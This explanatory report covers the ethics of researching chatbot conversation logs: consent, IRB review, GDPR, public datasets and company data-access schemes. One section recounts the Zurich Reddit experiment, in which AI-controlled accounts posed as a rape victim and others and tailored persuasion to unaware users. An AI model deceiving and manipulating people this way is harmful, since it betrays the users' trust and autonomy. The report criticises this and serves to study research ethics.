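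Facebook then measured the emotional words in the users' own posts. When the feed showed fewer positive posts, the share of positive words was 0.1 percentage points lower than in the control group, and the share of negative words was 0.04 points higher. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These differences are tiny, and word counts are a rough guide to mood. But the average reveals little about how the altered feed affected someone who was already depressed, and the researchers did not report screening for such people.

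The paper claimed that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they created their accounts. Cornell's IRB did not review the experiment. The university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had access "only to results", never to user data, so he was not directly engaged in human research. VentureBeat reported that Michelle Meyer, a professor who writes on research ethics, agreed that federal policy did not require Cornell's board to review it.

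*Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), a post on the law blog The Laboratorium, compares accounts of the study that are hard to reconcile. The paper lists all three authors as having designed the research, while Cornell described the university researchers' part as initial discussions, analyzing results and helping to write the paper. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal, said the authors had told her that Cornell's board had approved the study as a "pre-existing dataset". Cornell said its board had concluded that no review was required. "Pre-existing" is also an odd description, because the data came from an experiment that the university researchers helped to design.

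Cornell's reasoning nevertheless follows the regulation closely. The definition of a human subject does not mention an investigator who helps to plan an experiment and receives only the results. Verma acknowledged that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule when it collected the data, and that the rule did not prohibit the authors from using them. Each institution could therefore say that it had followed the rules, although no independent board had approved hiding posts from hundreds of thousands of people. Relias Media's *Special Report* describes the Cornell connection as a gray area, because the university was subject to federal rules and Facebook was not.

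A chatbot company could create the same gap in ethics review. Suppose it gives half its distressed users a warmer style of reply and measures whether they keep talking. Two professors help choose the wording, and the company sends them a table of results with no names or messages. By Cornell's reasoning, their university would not need to review the experiment, even though it could make someone more dependent on a chatbot during a crisis.

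Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers differed because it used existing conversations, so it did not expose users to a new kind of reply. Universities could close much of the gap by requiring review whenever their staff help design an experiment on people, whoever holds the data. Journals could ask to see the board's decision instead of accepting the authors' description of it.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

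From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-controlled accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. They were testing how well AI could persuade people in a real debate, and the users didn't know they were part of an experiment. Some accounts had false identities, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For one group of comments, a language model first inferred the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

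The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. After the experiment ended, the researchers told the moderators about it, who complained to the university and informed the forum in April 2025. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it, and that telling people beforehand would have ruined the test. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human ones. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally.

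The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had seen the plan a year earlier. According to the university, the committee warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding, and the researchers remained responsible for what they did. The moderators also reported that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

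A US board with authority over such a study would have had more power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a board can require changes, reject a study or suspend it, and university officials can't approve what the board has rejected. Researchers must also get approval before changing an approved plan, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. A US board might still have allowed some deception, but the researchers would have had to follow its conditions.

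A committee that can only advise has some influence if it acts early. It can put its conditions in writing, ask for a written reply to each one, and send unresolved objections to the dean or the funder. If a journal requires proof of ethics approval, the committee can withhold that proof until the researchers meet the conditions. In Zurich the consequences came too late to help the people who had confided in a fictitious rape victim. The university formally warned the lead researcher, the committee promised stricter review that would include contact with online communities, and the researchers decided not to publish.

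### Reading logs is different from experimenting on users

Facebook and the Zurich researchers changed what people saw. A team that reads existing logs cannot change those conversations, so the main danger is that it will expose or misuse them. An experiment carries that danger too, and can also harm people while it is running. Under the Common Rule, manipulating a person's surroundings for research counts as an intervention. The exemption for secondary research covers only the use of information, so an experiment that changes a chatbot's replies does not qualify.

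The invented team's study is closer to reading logs, although recruiting donors counts as interaction. If the team later asked the company to test a new safeguard on half its users, it should submit the test as a new study and not describe the resulting logs as existing data, even if they exist by the time the team receives them.

### European committees and data-protection duties

Europe has no single equivalent of the Common Rule for social research. Whether a chatbot study needs an ethics committee's approval, and whether the committee can stop the study, depends on the country, the university and the funder. Data-protection law, including the GDPR, applies even if a committee has approved the study, and complying with it does not guarantee that the study is ethical.

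Under the GDPR, the team needs a legal basis to use personal data, such as the donors' consent or, at many public universities, a task in the public interest. Chat logs will almost certainly include special-category data, which need a further justification, such as explicit consent or a provision for scientific research in EU or national law with safeguards for the people concerned. National rules differ, so a team with partners in Germany and France may need to check both countries' rules.

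The team will probably also have to do a data protection impact assessment before starting. The GDPR requires one when the use of data is likely to create a high risk for people, and gives large-scale use of special-category data as an example. In the assessment, the team describes what it will do with the data, why it needs them, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risk. If the risk remains high, the team must consult the data-protection regulator, which can prohibit the work. Researchers may therefore face a binding decision about their data even if their university's ethics committee only advises.

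The Common Rule and the GDPR can lead to opposite results for the same dataset. A public dataset can qualify for an exemption under the Common Rule even if it identifies people, but the GDPR still applies to personal data that someone has posted online. If people have clearly made their own health information public, one of the GDPR's protections no longer applies to it, but researchers still need a legal basis to use it. The GDPR is less useful for ethical questions that go beyond data protection. Researchers planning a persuasion experiment may identify every risk to the data in an impact assessment and still not know whether they should pretend to be a rape victim.

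The Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society, publishes guidance that does not depend on either legal system. *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* (2020) lists questions for each stage of a project, from design through collection, analysis and publication to what happens to the data at the end. The questions cover what people expected when they wrote, how vulnerable they are, and what harm publication could do. They also cover risks to the researchers, which matter to a team that will spend months reading about self-harm. The guidelines are voluntary and often leave the answer to the researcher's judgment. They are most useful where the law requires too little. For example, a conversation shared by link may meet the US test for public data, but a team following the guidelines would still ask whether the user expected a stranger to study it.

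### How much review is worth having

Many researchers would prefer less review, for good reasons. Companies change their chatbots often, so a delay of a few months can leave researchers studying a product that people no longer use. Board members may know a lot about clinical trials but little about how a long chat log can reveal its author. The company can analyze the same conversations without outside approval, so strict review may slow down only the company's critics. After the Facebook controversy, the bioethicist Eric Meslin warned in Relias Media that harsh criticism of one company could "drive research underground and make it more secretive".

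The objection that review delays research is strongest for studies of public data or company totals, where a short check by the IRB office should usually be enough. It is weaker for donated histories, because donors can accept risks for themselves but not for the friends and relatives they wrote about, and they may not foresee what a reader could infer from two years of messages. Someone outside the team should examine the plan before the team collects any data. Companies don't have to go through review, which is a reason to ask more of them but doesn't make a university's copy of the logs any safer.

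Boards could also save time without lowering their requirements by approving a standard procedure for donation studies, with fixed rules for storing data and handling messages about suicide. They would then review only what is different in each new project. The hypothetical team should send the IRB office its plan before recruiting anyone, along with a realistic sample chat history containing invented details. The office cannot judge whether a log is identifiable, or how much harm a leak could do, from a form that describes the data only as "text without names".

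## Getting consent, and what to do when it cannot be obtained

The hypothetical team recruits its own donors, so it can ask each of them for consent before receiving any files. If it later wants a million logs from the company, it will have no direct way to ask the users for consent. The company may say that its users have already agreed, but they have usually agreed to something other than research.

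### Terms, settings and consent

People who use ChatGPT accept its terms of service and, if they leave a data-use setting on, let the company use their conversations for its own purposes, mainly to improve its models. Informed consent to a study requires more. The person must know who is doing the research, what it is for and what could go wrong, and must be free to refuse without losing anything they already have. Accepting the terms of service doesn't meet that last requirement, because people who refuse them can't use ChatGPT.

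A setting that is on by default is weak evidence of agreement, because some users who leave it on have never seen it. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, data sharing is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Users can opt out, but if they then rate a reply with a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* adds that opting out covers only new conversations, so it does not cover earlier ones, which may include a user's most private messages.

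*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what six US companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had told their users by May 2025. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy, followed the links to further policies, and opened new accounts to find the documents that new users see. They compared the companies' practices mainly using categories from California's consumer privacy law. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default. Most let users opt out, but some did not. Some kept chats indefinitely, and four appeared to include children's chats in training. OpenAI's rules were spread over at least six documents.

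The study covers companies' disclosures, which may differ from their practices and can change. But it undermines the claim that users knowingly agreed. King and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people rarely read privacy policies and often misunderstand them when they do. A researcher who treats those policies as consent would be relying on documents that most of the subjects have never opened.

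### Project Lily

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked internal documents and real prompts. The contractors did not see usernames, but they could see whole conversations, some with sensitive personal details. They used the conversations to make ChatGPT less flattering and less likely to present itself as human. OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first, but acknowledged that some sensitive details got through.

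Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers could also see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. It sometimes showed what the person had used ChatGPT for before and where they might live. Even without a name, a reader with that summary knows more about the user than they would from the conversation alone.

The evidence about what users knew is thin. One person who worked with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations, which is an informed opinion, but nobody asked the users. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, ChatGPT users tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, but this vague doubt doesn't show that they knew a contractor might read them.

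OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about human readers, but it pointed to a help page after the story was published. By December 2026, OpenAI stated on a help page that authorized staff and outside service providers may access content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It also asked users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. The page shows only the date of its last update, so readers can't tell how long that wording has been there. OpenAI's separate page on model training does not mention human readers.

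Two users filed a proposed class action within days, alleging that OpenAI had misled them about their privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Other companies use human readers too. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats.

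European law may put more weight on telling people. Constantin cites a September 2025 judgment, *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an organization collecting people's data must inform them at that time about a planned transfer of their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. The case was about an EU agency, and Constantin infers that it also applies to OpenAI. If so, a company that plans to share coded logs with a university cannot skip telling users just because the researchers will not see names.

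Researchers do not have users' permission to read their chats just because a company's contractors already do. One more careful reader may add little to the loss of privacy, especially if researchers work on the company's computers. But the users agreed at most to product improvement, and the company's failure to explain clearly who reads their chats does not extend that agreement to research.

### What WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M users agreed to

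The two big public datasets were more open with their users than most companies are. WildChat asked for consent in two steps. Users first agreed to let it use their conversations, and technical details such as IP addresses, for research and commercial products, and to let it publish them. They then confirmed in a separate message that their data might be published or shared.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler consent procedure. Visitors to the website did not need to register but had to accept its terms of use, which the researchers treated as consent to release the conversations. The terms described the service as a research preview and reserved the right to distribute the dialogue under an open license.

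The Common Rule lists what a person should learn before consenting to a study. The table compares some of these items with the two agreements.

| What a participant should learn | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| That this is research, and its purpose | Mentions research, along with other uses | Mentions a research preview but no particular study |
| What will happen to the data | Clear about collection and publication | Clear about distribution, but within general terms |
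| Foreseeable risks | Does not explain how publication could hurt someone | Warns about offensive replies, not about exposure |
| How far the data stay confidential | Makes clear that others may see them | Makes clear that others may see them |
| Freedom to refuse and to stop later | People can leave the site; no clear way to withdraw old chats | The same |

WildChat comes closer because its second message singles out the fact users would most want to know. Nobody could name in advance the hundreds of studies that would follow, so neither agreement is informed consent to a named study. Both resemble what the Common Rule calls broad consent, a general permission to store identifiable information and use it in future research. But valid broad consent must also describe the kinds of research that might follow and explain the risks.

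Free access also makes it harder to judge how freely users chose to take part. In 2023, people generally had to pay to use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, while WildChat offered it for free. That is a fair exchange for someone who wants help with code and understands that strangers may read the conversation. Someone without money who wants to talk about an abusive partner has more reason to accept the terms, and could be harmed more if strangers read the conversation. The hypothetical team can reasonably use both datasets to test its software, but it should not describe their users as having consented to a study of distress.

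### What users find acceptable

Tran and colleagues ran an experiment to find out which protections matter to people. Each of the 300 respondents read 30 data-sharing scenarios in which seven details varied at random: the recipient, the country, the purpose, the kind of conversation, whether the user had agreed to the sharing or knew about it, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether personal details had been removed. Respondents rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them, each on a 100-point scale.

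In the baseline scenario, a user consented to a US hospital receiving their anonymized conversations, without personal details, to improve people's experience with AI. The average ratings were 41 for appropriateness and 62 for concern. The table shows how some changes to the scenario affected these ratings.

| Change from the baseline | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| User told about the collection, but not asked | −0.4 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
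| User neither asked nor told | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Conversations not anonymized | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
| Recipient is a university social scientist | +0.3 (not significant) | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Recipient is a big technology company | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Purpose is personalized advertising | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

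The ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 31 points, and even the largest effect was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Removing all three safeguards would lower the appropriateness rating from 41 to about 34, but sharing is rated below the midpoint of the scale even with all three in place. Telling people did about as well as asking them. If that result holds in real life, a clear notice could make up for much of the loss in appropriateness when researchers cannot get consent, though people would still have no choice.

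The finding that respondents saw no difference between a social scientist and an advertiser is harder to believe. Half of them finished the survey in 17.5 minutes or less, which leaves little more than half a minute for each scenario, so they may have skimmed the details. Another answer in the same survey suggests that people do care where their chats go. Their willingness to give chatbots access to their chat history in return for more personalized replies averaged 63 out of 100. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but using a chat to help its writer seems more acceptable than passing it to someone else.

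*"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (Fiesler and Proferes, 2018), an earlier survey of 268 Twitter users, found more attention to context. Few respondents had known that researchers might use their public tweets, and a majority thought researchers should ask first. But their answers depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the researchers would present the tweets. Fiesler and Proferes asked about these circumstances directly, which may have led people to draw distinctions they would miss in a dense scenario. Even so, many Twitter users expected to be asked about tweets that were already public, so researchers should not assume that chatbot users expect less.

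### Are shared links free to use?

ChatGPT users can create a link to a conversation, and in 2025 some of those conversations appeared in Google search results. Tran and colleagues recount that the conversations included passport numbers, medical records and employment histories. OpenAI had offered a checkbox that made a shared chat discoverable by search engines, and withdrew it after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also posted shared chats for search engines to index, though without the user's name.

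These pages were public in the sense that anyone could open them, but the users who wrote them may not have expected anyone to collect and study thousands of them. A user might have created a link to show one friend a conversation, and misunderstood the box or forgotten about it. Two older cases, both from social networks, show what can go wrong when researchers treat access as permission.

The first began at Harvard in 2006. Sociologists who wanted to study how friendships and cultural tastes develop together downloaded the Facebook profiles of an entire class of first-year students, about 1,600 people, with permission from Facebook and the university. Harvard's review board approved the project, but the researchers did not ask the students for their consent. The team released the first part of the data in September 2008, under the name "Tastes, Ties, and Time", for other scholars to use.

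To protect the students, the researchers removed names and student numbers, did not name the college, delayed releasing the details of students' tastes, and made other researchers promise not to identify anyone. Michael Zimmer, a privacy scholar, nevertheless worked out within days that the college was Harvard, as he recounts in *"But the data is already public"* (2010). He did so without downloading the dataset. He relied on its public codebook, which gave the size of the class and listed unusual subjects of study, and on one researcher's description of a distinctive system for choosing housemates.

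Zimmer identified only the college, but the codebook showed that some countries had just one student in the class, so anyone who knew the college could have found those students. He also found that the researchers had used student research assistants to gather the profiles, and the assistants may have seen profiles that were visible only to other people at Harvard. The researchers defended the release partly by saying that the information was already on Facebook, but some of it may never have been public. The researchers took the dataset offline.

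In May 2016, Emil Kirkegaard, then a student in Denmark, and a colleague published data they had scraped from nearly 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid. The files held usernames, ages, locations, sexual orientation and answers to thousands of personal questions. Neither the users nor the company had consented. When critics asked whether he had anonymized the data, Kirkegaard answered that it was already public.

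OkCupid users could limit their profiles to people who had logged in, and the researchers seem to have collected the data through an account, so they probably published profiles that had never been public. Even when a profile was public, a stranger browsing OkCupid could read only one person's answers at a time, while the file let anyone search 70,000 people by religion or sexual taste and match the usernames with accounts elsewhere. Aarhus University, where Kirkegaard studied, said he had acted on his own. The Open Science Framework, a site for sharing research data, removed the files after OkCupid made a copyright claim.

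The Harvard team had a review board's approval and the company's permission, and the OkCupid team had neither. In both cases, those who defended the work because the data were public ignored who users expected to see their data and what others could do with it in a searchable collection. Shared ChatGPT links deserve more care than either dataset, because users may have written the text in private and published it later with a single click. Tran and colleagues report that ShareGPT, a large collection of shared conversations, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal details.

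The hypothetical team could reasonably count topics in conversations whose links people clearly meant to publish, such as links they posted on a public forum with a comment. It should leave out links it can find only because a search engine indexed them by mistake, drop conversations whose owners have since deleted the links, and avoid releasing its own copy of the conversations.

### When the person cannot consent in the ordinary way

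A donor who told a chatbot about her husband's drinking can consent only for herself. Her husband may be a human subject too if the text makes him identifiable, but asking for his consent would reveal what she said, which could put her in danger. *Accessing and Using Data without Informed Consent* (Joyce, Benwell and colleagues, 2025), an article about recordings of real conversations, counts a recording as one for which researchers cannot get consent if asking would create a risk to other participants. The team should ask its board to waive consent for people like the husband, and in return collect no facts about them beyond what it needs to understand the donor's messages.

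When the user is a child, US federal rules generally require a parent's permission, as well as the child's own agreement if the child is old enough to give it. But a 15-year-old who has told Character.AI about a violent father may not want either parent to know that the log exists. The rules let a review board waive a parent's permission if requiring it would not protect the child, and they give abused children as an example. The researchers must then provide some other protection, such as an independent adult who can advise the child.

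Company logs do not reliably show who is a child. In October 2026, a parent brought a proposed class action against OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii, aged 12 and 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), the complaint alleges that children can open an account by giving a name and saying they are at least 13, and that the terms of use are void for minors. No court has ruled on those claims. If a court accepts them, researchers will be unable to treat a child's acceptance of the terms as a valid contract, let alone as consent. The simplest course for a first study is to recruit adults and delete any messages they wrote before turning 18, unless they agree to include them.

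People who wrote during a crisis can often consent later. A donor who was suicidal in March may understand the study well in September, just as donors to the delusional spirals study could look back on the harm they reported. Researchers should ask about the donor's current condition, since the messages show only how the donor was when writing them. The team could ask each donor to explain in their own words what will happen to the file and what could go wrong. If a donor believes the study will prove a chatbot is conscious, or can't see how a leak might affect them, the team should decline the file for now and offer to talk again in a few weeks.

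Even a donor who understands the study may find it painful to reread the log. Donors should be able to remove conversations by date or keyword, so that they can keep distressing ones out of the study without rereading them.

Parents who offer their dead daughter's chatbot history are hard to refuse. They may want to spare another family the same loss, and her log may show how a safeguard failed in a way that no living donor's log can. But because their agreement is not hers, the research team should ask whether they have legal authority over the account, whether she said anything about who could read her messages, and whether another close relative objects. It should also ask about any lawsuit against the company, since a court might demand the team's notes. If she had deleted the conversations or kept the account secret from her parents, the team should give those choices more weight than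 the fact that the Common Rule no longer protects her. If nothing suggests she would have objected, the team could limit itself to reading the conversations relevant to her death, without quoting them.

### Withdrawal after the analysis has begun

The Common Rule requires researchers to tell people that they can stop taking part at any time. A request to withdraw is easy to honor before anyone has opened the donor's file. Deleting the original file after six months does not undo earlier uses of the donor's messages. By then, the team may have copied them into a coding sheet, sent them to an outside AI model, used them to train a program that detects distress, and included them in a published percentage.

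US guidance lets researchers keep and analyze data they collected before someone withdrew, provided they follow the approved plan. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, and researchers can refuse to erase data if erasing it would seriously damage the research. The invented team could therefore legally keep much of a donor's data, which would not reassure a donor who has just realized that their employer might recognize them.

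Deleting a conversation may not remove every copy. OpenAI erases chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, or must keep them for security or legal reasons. Conversations in public datasets are harder to remove because thousands of people may have copies. The license for LMSYS-Chat-1M lets its creators ask anyone who has downloaded the dataset to delete all or part of it. This clause is sensible, but removing a conversation this way requires the user to find it among a million others and every recipient to comply.

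The team should therefore promise donors only the deletion it can carry out. Until a stated date, it can delete a donor's log and everything derived from it. After that date, it can delete the log and leave it out of any new analysis, but published totals will stay. To keep this promise, the team will need a list of codes linking each donor to a file, and it must protect that list because it could reveal who the donors are. If the team destroys the list early to protect privacy, it should tell donors beforehand that they can no longer withdraw once the list is gone.

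### Waiving consent for a million logs

Suppose the company now offers the team a million full histories with the account names removed. If the review board decides that the text does not identify anyone, or that an exemption applies, the Common Rule does not require consent. Otherwise, the team must get consent or ask for a waiver under section 46.116(f), which sets five conditions.

The research must involve no more than minimal risk. No one will change the chatbot's replies, so the risk is that users will be identified. If even one history in 10,000 lets a reader recognize the writer, a million histories include 100 recognizable people, some of whom have written about suicide or an affair. A board could accept that risk if researchers worked on the company's computers and took away only codes, but it should be much more reluctant to let them keep a full copy at the university.

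It must also be impracticable to do the research without a waiver. The company can ask a million users for consent by messaging them through its own app, and the expense and inconvenience of doing so are weak reasons for a waiver. A better reason is that the people who agree would differ from the rest. If 3% agreed, the team would have 30,000 histories. That would be plenty for studying how safeguards work in long conversations but a poor basis for estimating how many users receive a dangerous answer, so a waiver is easier to justify for the second question.

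If the histories are identifiable, the team must explain why it could not practicably use them in a non-identifiable form. It needs each person's messages in order, to see what happens after the fortieth message, but it probably doesn't need exact dates, locations, uploaded photographs or the names of friends, which the company could remove before sharing the histories. If totals from the company would answer the research question, the team cannot justify asking for the full text.

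The waiver must not harm people's rights and welfare. The team should exclude everyone who has turned off data sharing, because that is a clear sign of reluctance. Leaving the setting on still does not amount to consent to research. The team should also exclude accounts that probably belong to children, and it should check what the company promised when it collected the messages. Under the Common Rule, a board cannot waive consent for anyone who was asked for broad consent and refused.

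Finally, researchers must give people relevant information afterwards when appropriate. The company could post a notice naming the university, the purpose and the period covered. Posting it a month beforehand, with a button to opt out, would be better. Many people would miss the notice, so it would not amount to informed consent. But the experiment by Tran and colleagues suggests that users mind secret collection most, and advance notice would also let journalists and privacy groups object while the plan could still be changed.

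Joyce and colleagues propose a shorter test for research without consent. The research must have real value, be impossible to do with another design, and carry little or no risk of harm. They also compare chat logs to routine recordings that institutions already hold, such as calls to emergency services and helplines. Callers may hear that the recording could be used for research, but they are told far less than informed consent would require. Researchers have used such recordings to improve services, usually under ethical oversight. The comparison supports access to chat logs for a purpose as serious as suicide prevention, though a chat history may cover two years rather than a single conversation.

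Together, these conditions favor a narrow request. A board could reasonably waive consent if researchers read only a random sample of long conversations, on the company's computers, after a public notice and with children and opted-out users removed. The team would struggle to justify copying all million histories to its own computers just because the company had offered them. Even with a waiver, the GDPR would still apply to any users in Europe.

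### What the consent form should contain

Consent forms have grown long and hard to follow, Joyce and colleagues observe, and social researchers often can't say in advance exactly what they will analyze. The Common Rule requires a form to begin with a short summary of the facts most likely to affect someone's decision. For donated logs, that summary should fit on a phone screen, with the details below it:

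- The researchers, their university, who pays for the study, and whether the chatbot company has any part in it.
- The question they want to answer, and the kinds of later research they might do with the same logs.
- Everything in the exported file, including memory entries, images and chats the donor may have forgotten, with a realistic example.
- What the software removes before a person reads anything, and what it can miss, such as a description of the donor's workplace.
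- Who will read the messages, where the team will store them, and when it will delete them.
- How someone could recognize the donor, and what could follow if a friend, an employer or a court obtained the log.
- What the team will do if it finds a message about suicide or violence, including how long it may take before anyone reads it.
- The donor's payment, which should not depend on how private the messages are and which the donor keeps after withdrawing.
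- The last date for complete withdrawal, and what will remain after it.
- Whom to contact with a question or a complaint, including someone outside the team.

The consent form should have separate checkboxes, unchecked by default, for sharing the log with other researchers and for publishing quotations from it. Donors who want to help with the study may not agree to either use, and a single signature would force them to accept both or not take part.

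The form must also name every outside AI model that will process the messages. "We may use automated tools" is too vague for someone deciding whether to send two years of private conversations to a second company. A better version is: "After removing names, we will send your messages to a model run by Company X in the United States. Its contract allows it to keep them for 30 days and forbids it to train on them." If the team later wants to use another company's model, it should ask participants again. The team could avoid the transfer by running an open model on the university's own computers, if it classifies the messages well enough.

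The team must then make sure that everyone works as the consent form describes. OpenAI says that by default it does not train on data sent through its paid interface for software developers, but that it may train on chats from personal accounts. A research assistant who pasted a donor's message into their own ChatGPT account to summarize it could break the form's promise.

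## Making a data-access agreement with a chatbot company

To count how many users receive a dangerous answer, the hypothetical team needs access to the company's logs. It can get that access only if the company agrees or a law requires it. Companies have given outside researchers access under four main arrangements, which differ in who handles the conversations and who could notice a mistake.

| Form of access | Who handles the logs | What outside researchers see | Who could notice an error |
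|---|---|---|---|
| Joint authorship | A team of company staff and academics | What the company shows its co-authors, often only classified results | Members of that team |
| Joint study | The company for ordinary users, both partners for recruited participants | Results for ordinary users, and fuller data on participants who consented | The company for ordinary users, both partners for participants |
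| Aggregate access | The company's software and staff | Totals, category names and descriptions | Mostly the company |
| Dataset through an intermediary | The company, which prepares a file for other researchers | The file, often with added random noise | Researchers, if they have something to compare it with |

### Two studies with OpenAI

An academic who co-authors a study with a company's staff becomes part of the company's team. David Deming, a Harvard economist, was presenting his research at OpenAI's headquarters when the company's chief economist proposed a study of internal data, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) published the result as *How People Use ChatGPT*, the same title as the later donation study by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella. All seven authors except Deming gave an OpenAI affiliation or email address.

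Harvard's IRB approved the study. According to Sherwood News' *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*, the researchers sampled messages that logged-in adults sent between May 2024 and June 2025, excluding people who had opted out of model training. Language models sorted the messages by topic and purpose, and nobody on the team read them. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%.

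Published accounts disagree even on the size of the sample. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives it as 1.5 million conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, so OpenAI probably counted messages as conversations. The authors share their code on request, but without the messages nobody can use it to check whether the models sorted them correctly. OpenAI now also publishes regularly updated totals on ChatGPT use.

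In a joint study, the company and outside researchers can divide the work. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenAI's analysis of ordinary users with a trial that the company ran with the MIT Media Lab. In its analysis, OpenAI compared heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with a random group of voice users. Software made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, and no human read the conversations. Five broad classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness or dependence. Another 20 checked for details such as pet names, but only when a related broad classifier had found something, so a miss at the first stage carried over to the second.

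OpenAI also showed a short survey to both groups and linked the 4,076 responses to users' accounts. It followed about 6,000 heavy users over time. Most of these users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this small group, the one the invented team cares about. Only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough of their conversations in English for the researchers to compare their answers with their conversations.

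The trial recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. Each received a special ChatGPT account and $100 for using it at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The full report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), gives a total of more than 300,000 messages. People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier and socialized less, but the trial can't show that heavy use was the cause, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum.

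OpenAI and MIT obtained approval for the trial from WCG, a commercial IRB. The paper's abstract and main account of the methods mention approval only for the trial, not for the analysis of ordinary users. Phang and colleagues write that they recruited people, rather than quietly changing the chatbot for existing users, because they believe users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being. Facebook did not give its users that choice in the emotional contagion experiment.

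### How Anthropic Insights works

Under aggregate access, outsiders write the questions and the company's software answers them. Anthropic built its tool for its own staff under the name Clio and later renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the design, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how outside teams used it. If the invented team used the tool, the work would go as follows:

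1. The team writes a fixed list of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Some have set answers, such as "Does the user express distress: yes, no or unclear?" Others are open, such as "What does the user ask for after the chatbot suggests a helpline?" Software can also count things directly, such as the number of messages.
2. Claude reads each conversation in a random sample and answers every question, under instructions to leave out private details.
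3. The software tallies the set answers. It converts each open answer into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then uses a standard method called k-means to group answers whose numbers are close together.
4. The software drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts. Some small groups survive because it merges them with others.
5. Claude reads examples from each group, writes a title and description, and sorts the groups under broader headings. A further automated check removes groups whose descriptions contain private information.
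6. Anthropic's staff read every description before sending the results to the team.

The team would receive the descriptions, the size of each group, and tables showing how the answers to different questions overlap. It could therefore compare distressed users' conversations of more than 40 messages with shorter ones. It could not follow a user from one conversation to the next, because the tool does not yet support studies over time. The team could learn whether the chatbot's answers changed within a conversation only if it included that question in advance.

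Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But Anthropic warns that the original tests covered only questions about topics, so the published accuracy figures do not apply to questions about a user's emotions or the chatbot's behavior, both of which the hypothetical team would ask about.

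The tool is also poor at finding rare events, even serious ones, because it drops small groups. After an outside privacy audit, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will make rare events even harder to find. But when Anthropic's own safety staff use the tool to look for abuse, they switch off these minimums and can trace results to individual accounts.

### The 2026 pilot

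Anthropic began working with three outside groups in February 2026: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It chose groups it already knew and trusted to handle the problems of a pilot. Anthropic believes their studies were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

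Each group signed a collaboration agreement and submitted its questions. Anthropic's researchers helped word the questions so that the tool could answer them, and checked the proposals for legal risk. Anthropic says its researchers did not steer the groups away from findings that might embarrass the company. The groups tested their questions on WildChat and revised them. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff then reviewed the final versions, and the company ran them on conversations from April and May 2026, excluding those of business customers.

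| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people and AI divide work | How people feel while using Claude | How much time AI saves programmers |
| Conversations | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | About 250,000 from Claude.ai | About 250,000 from Claude Code |
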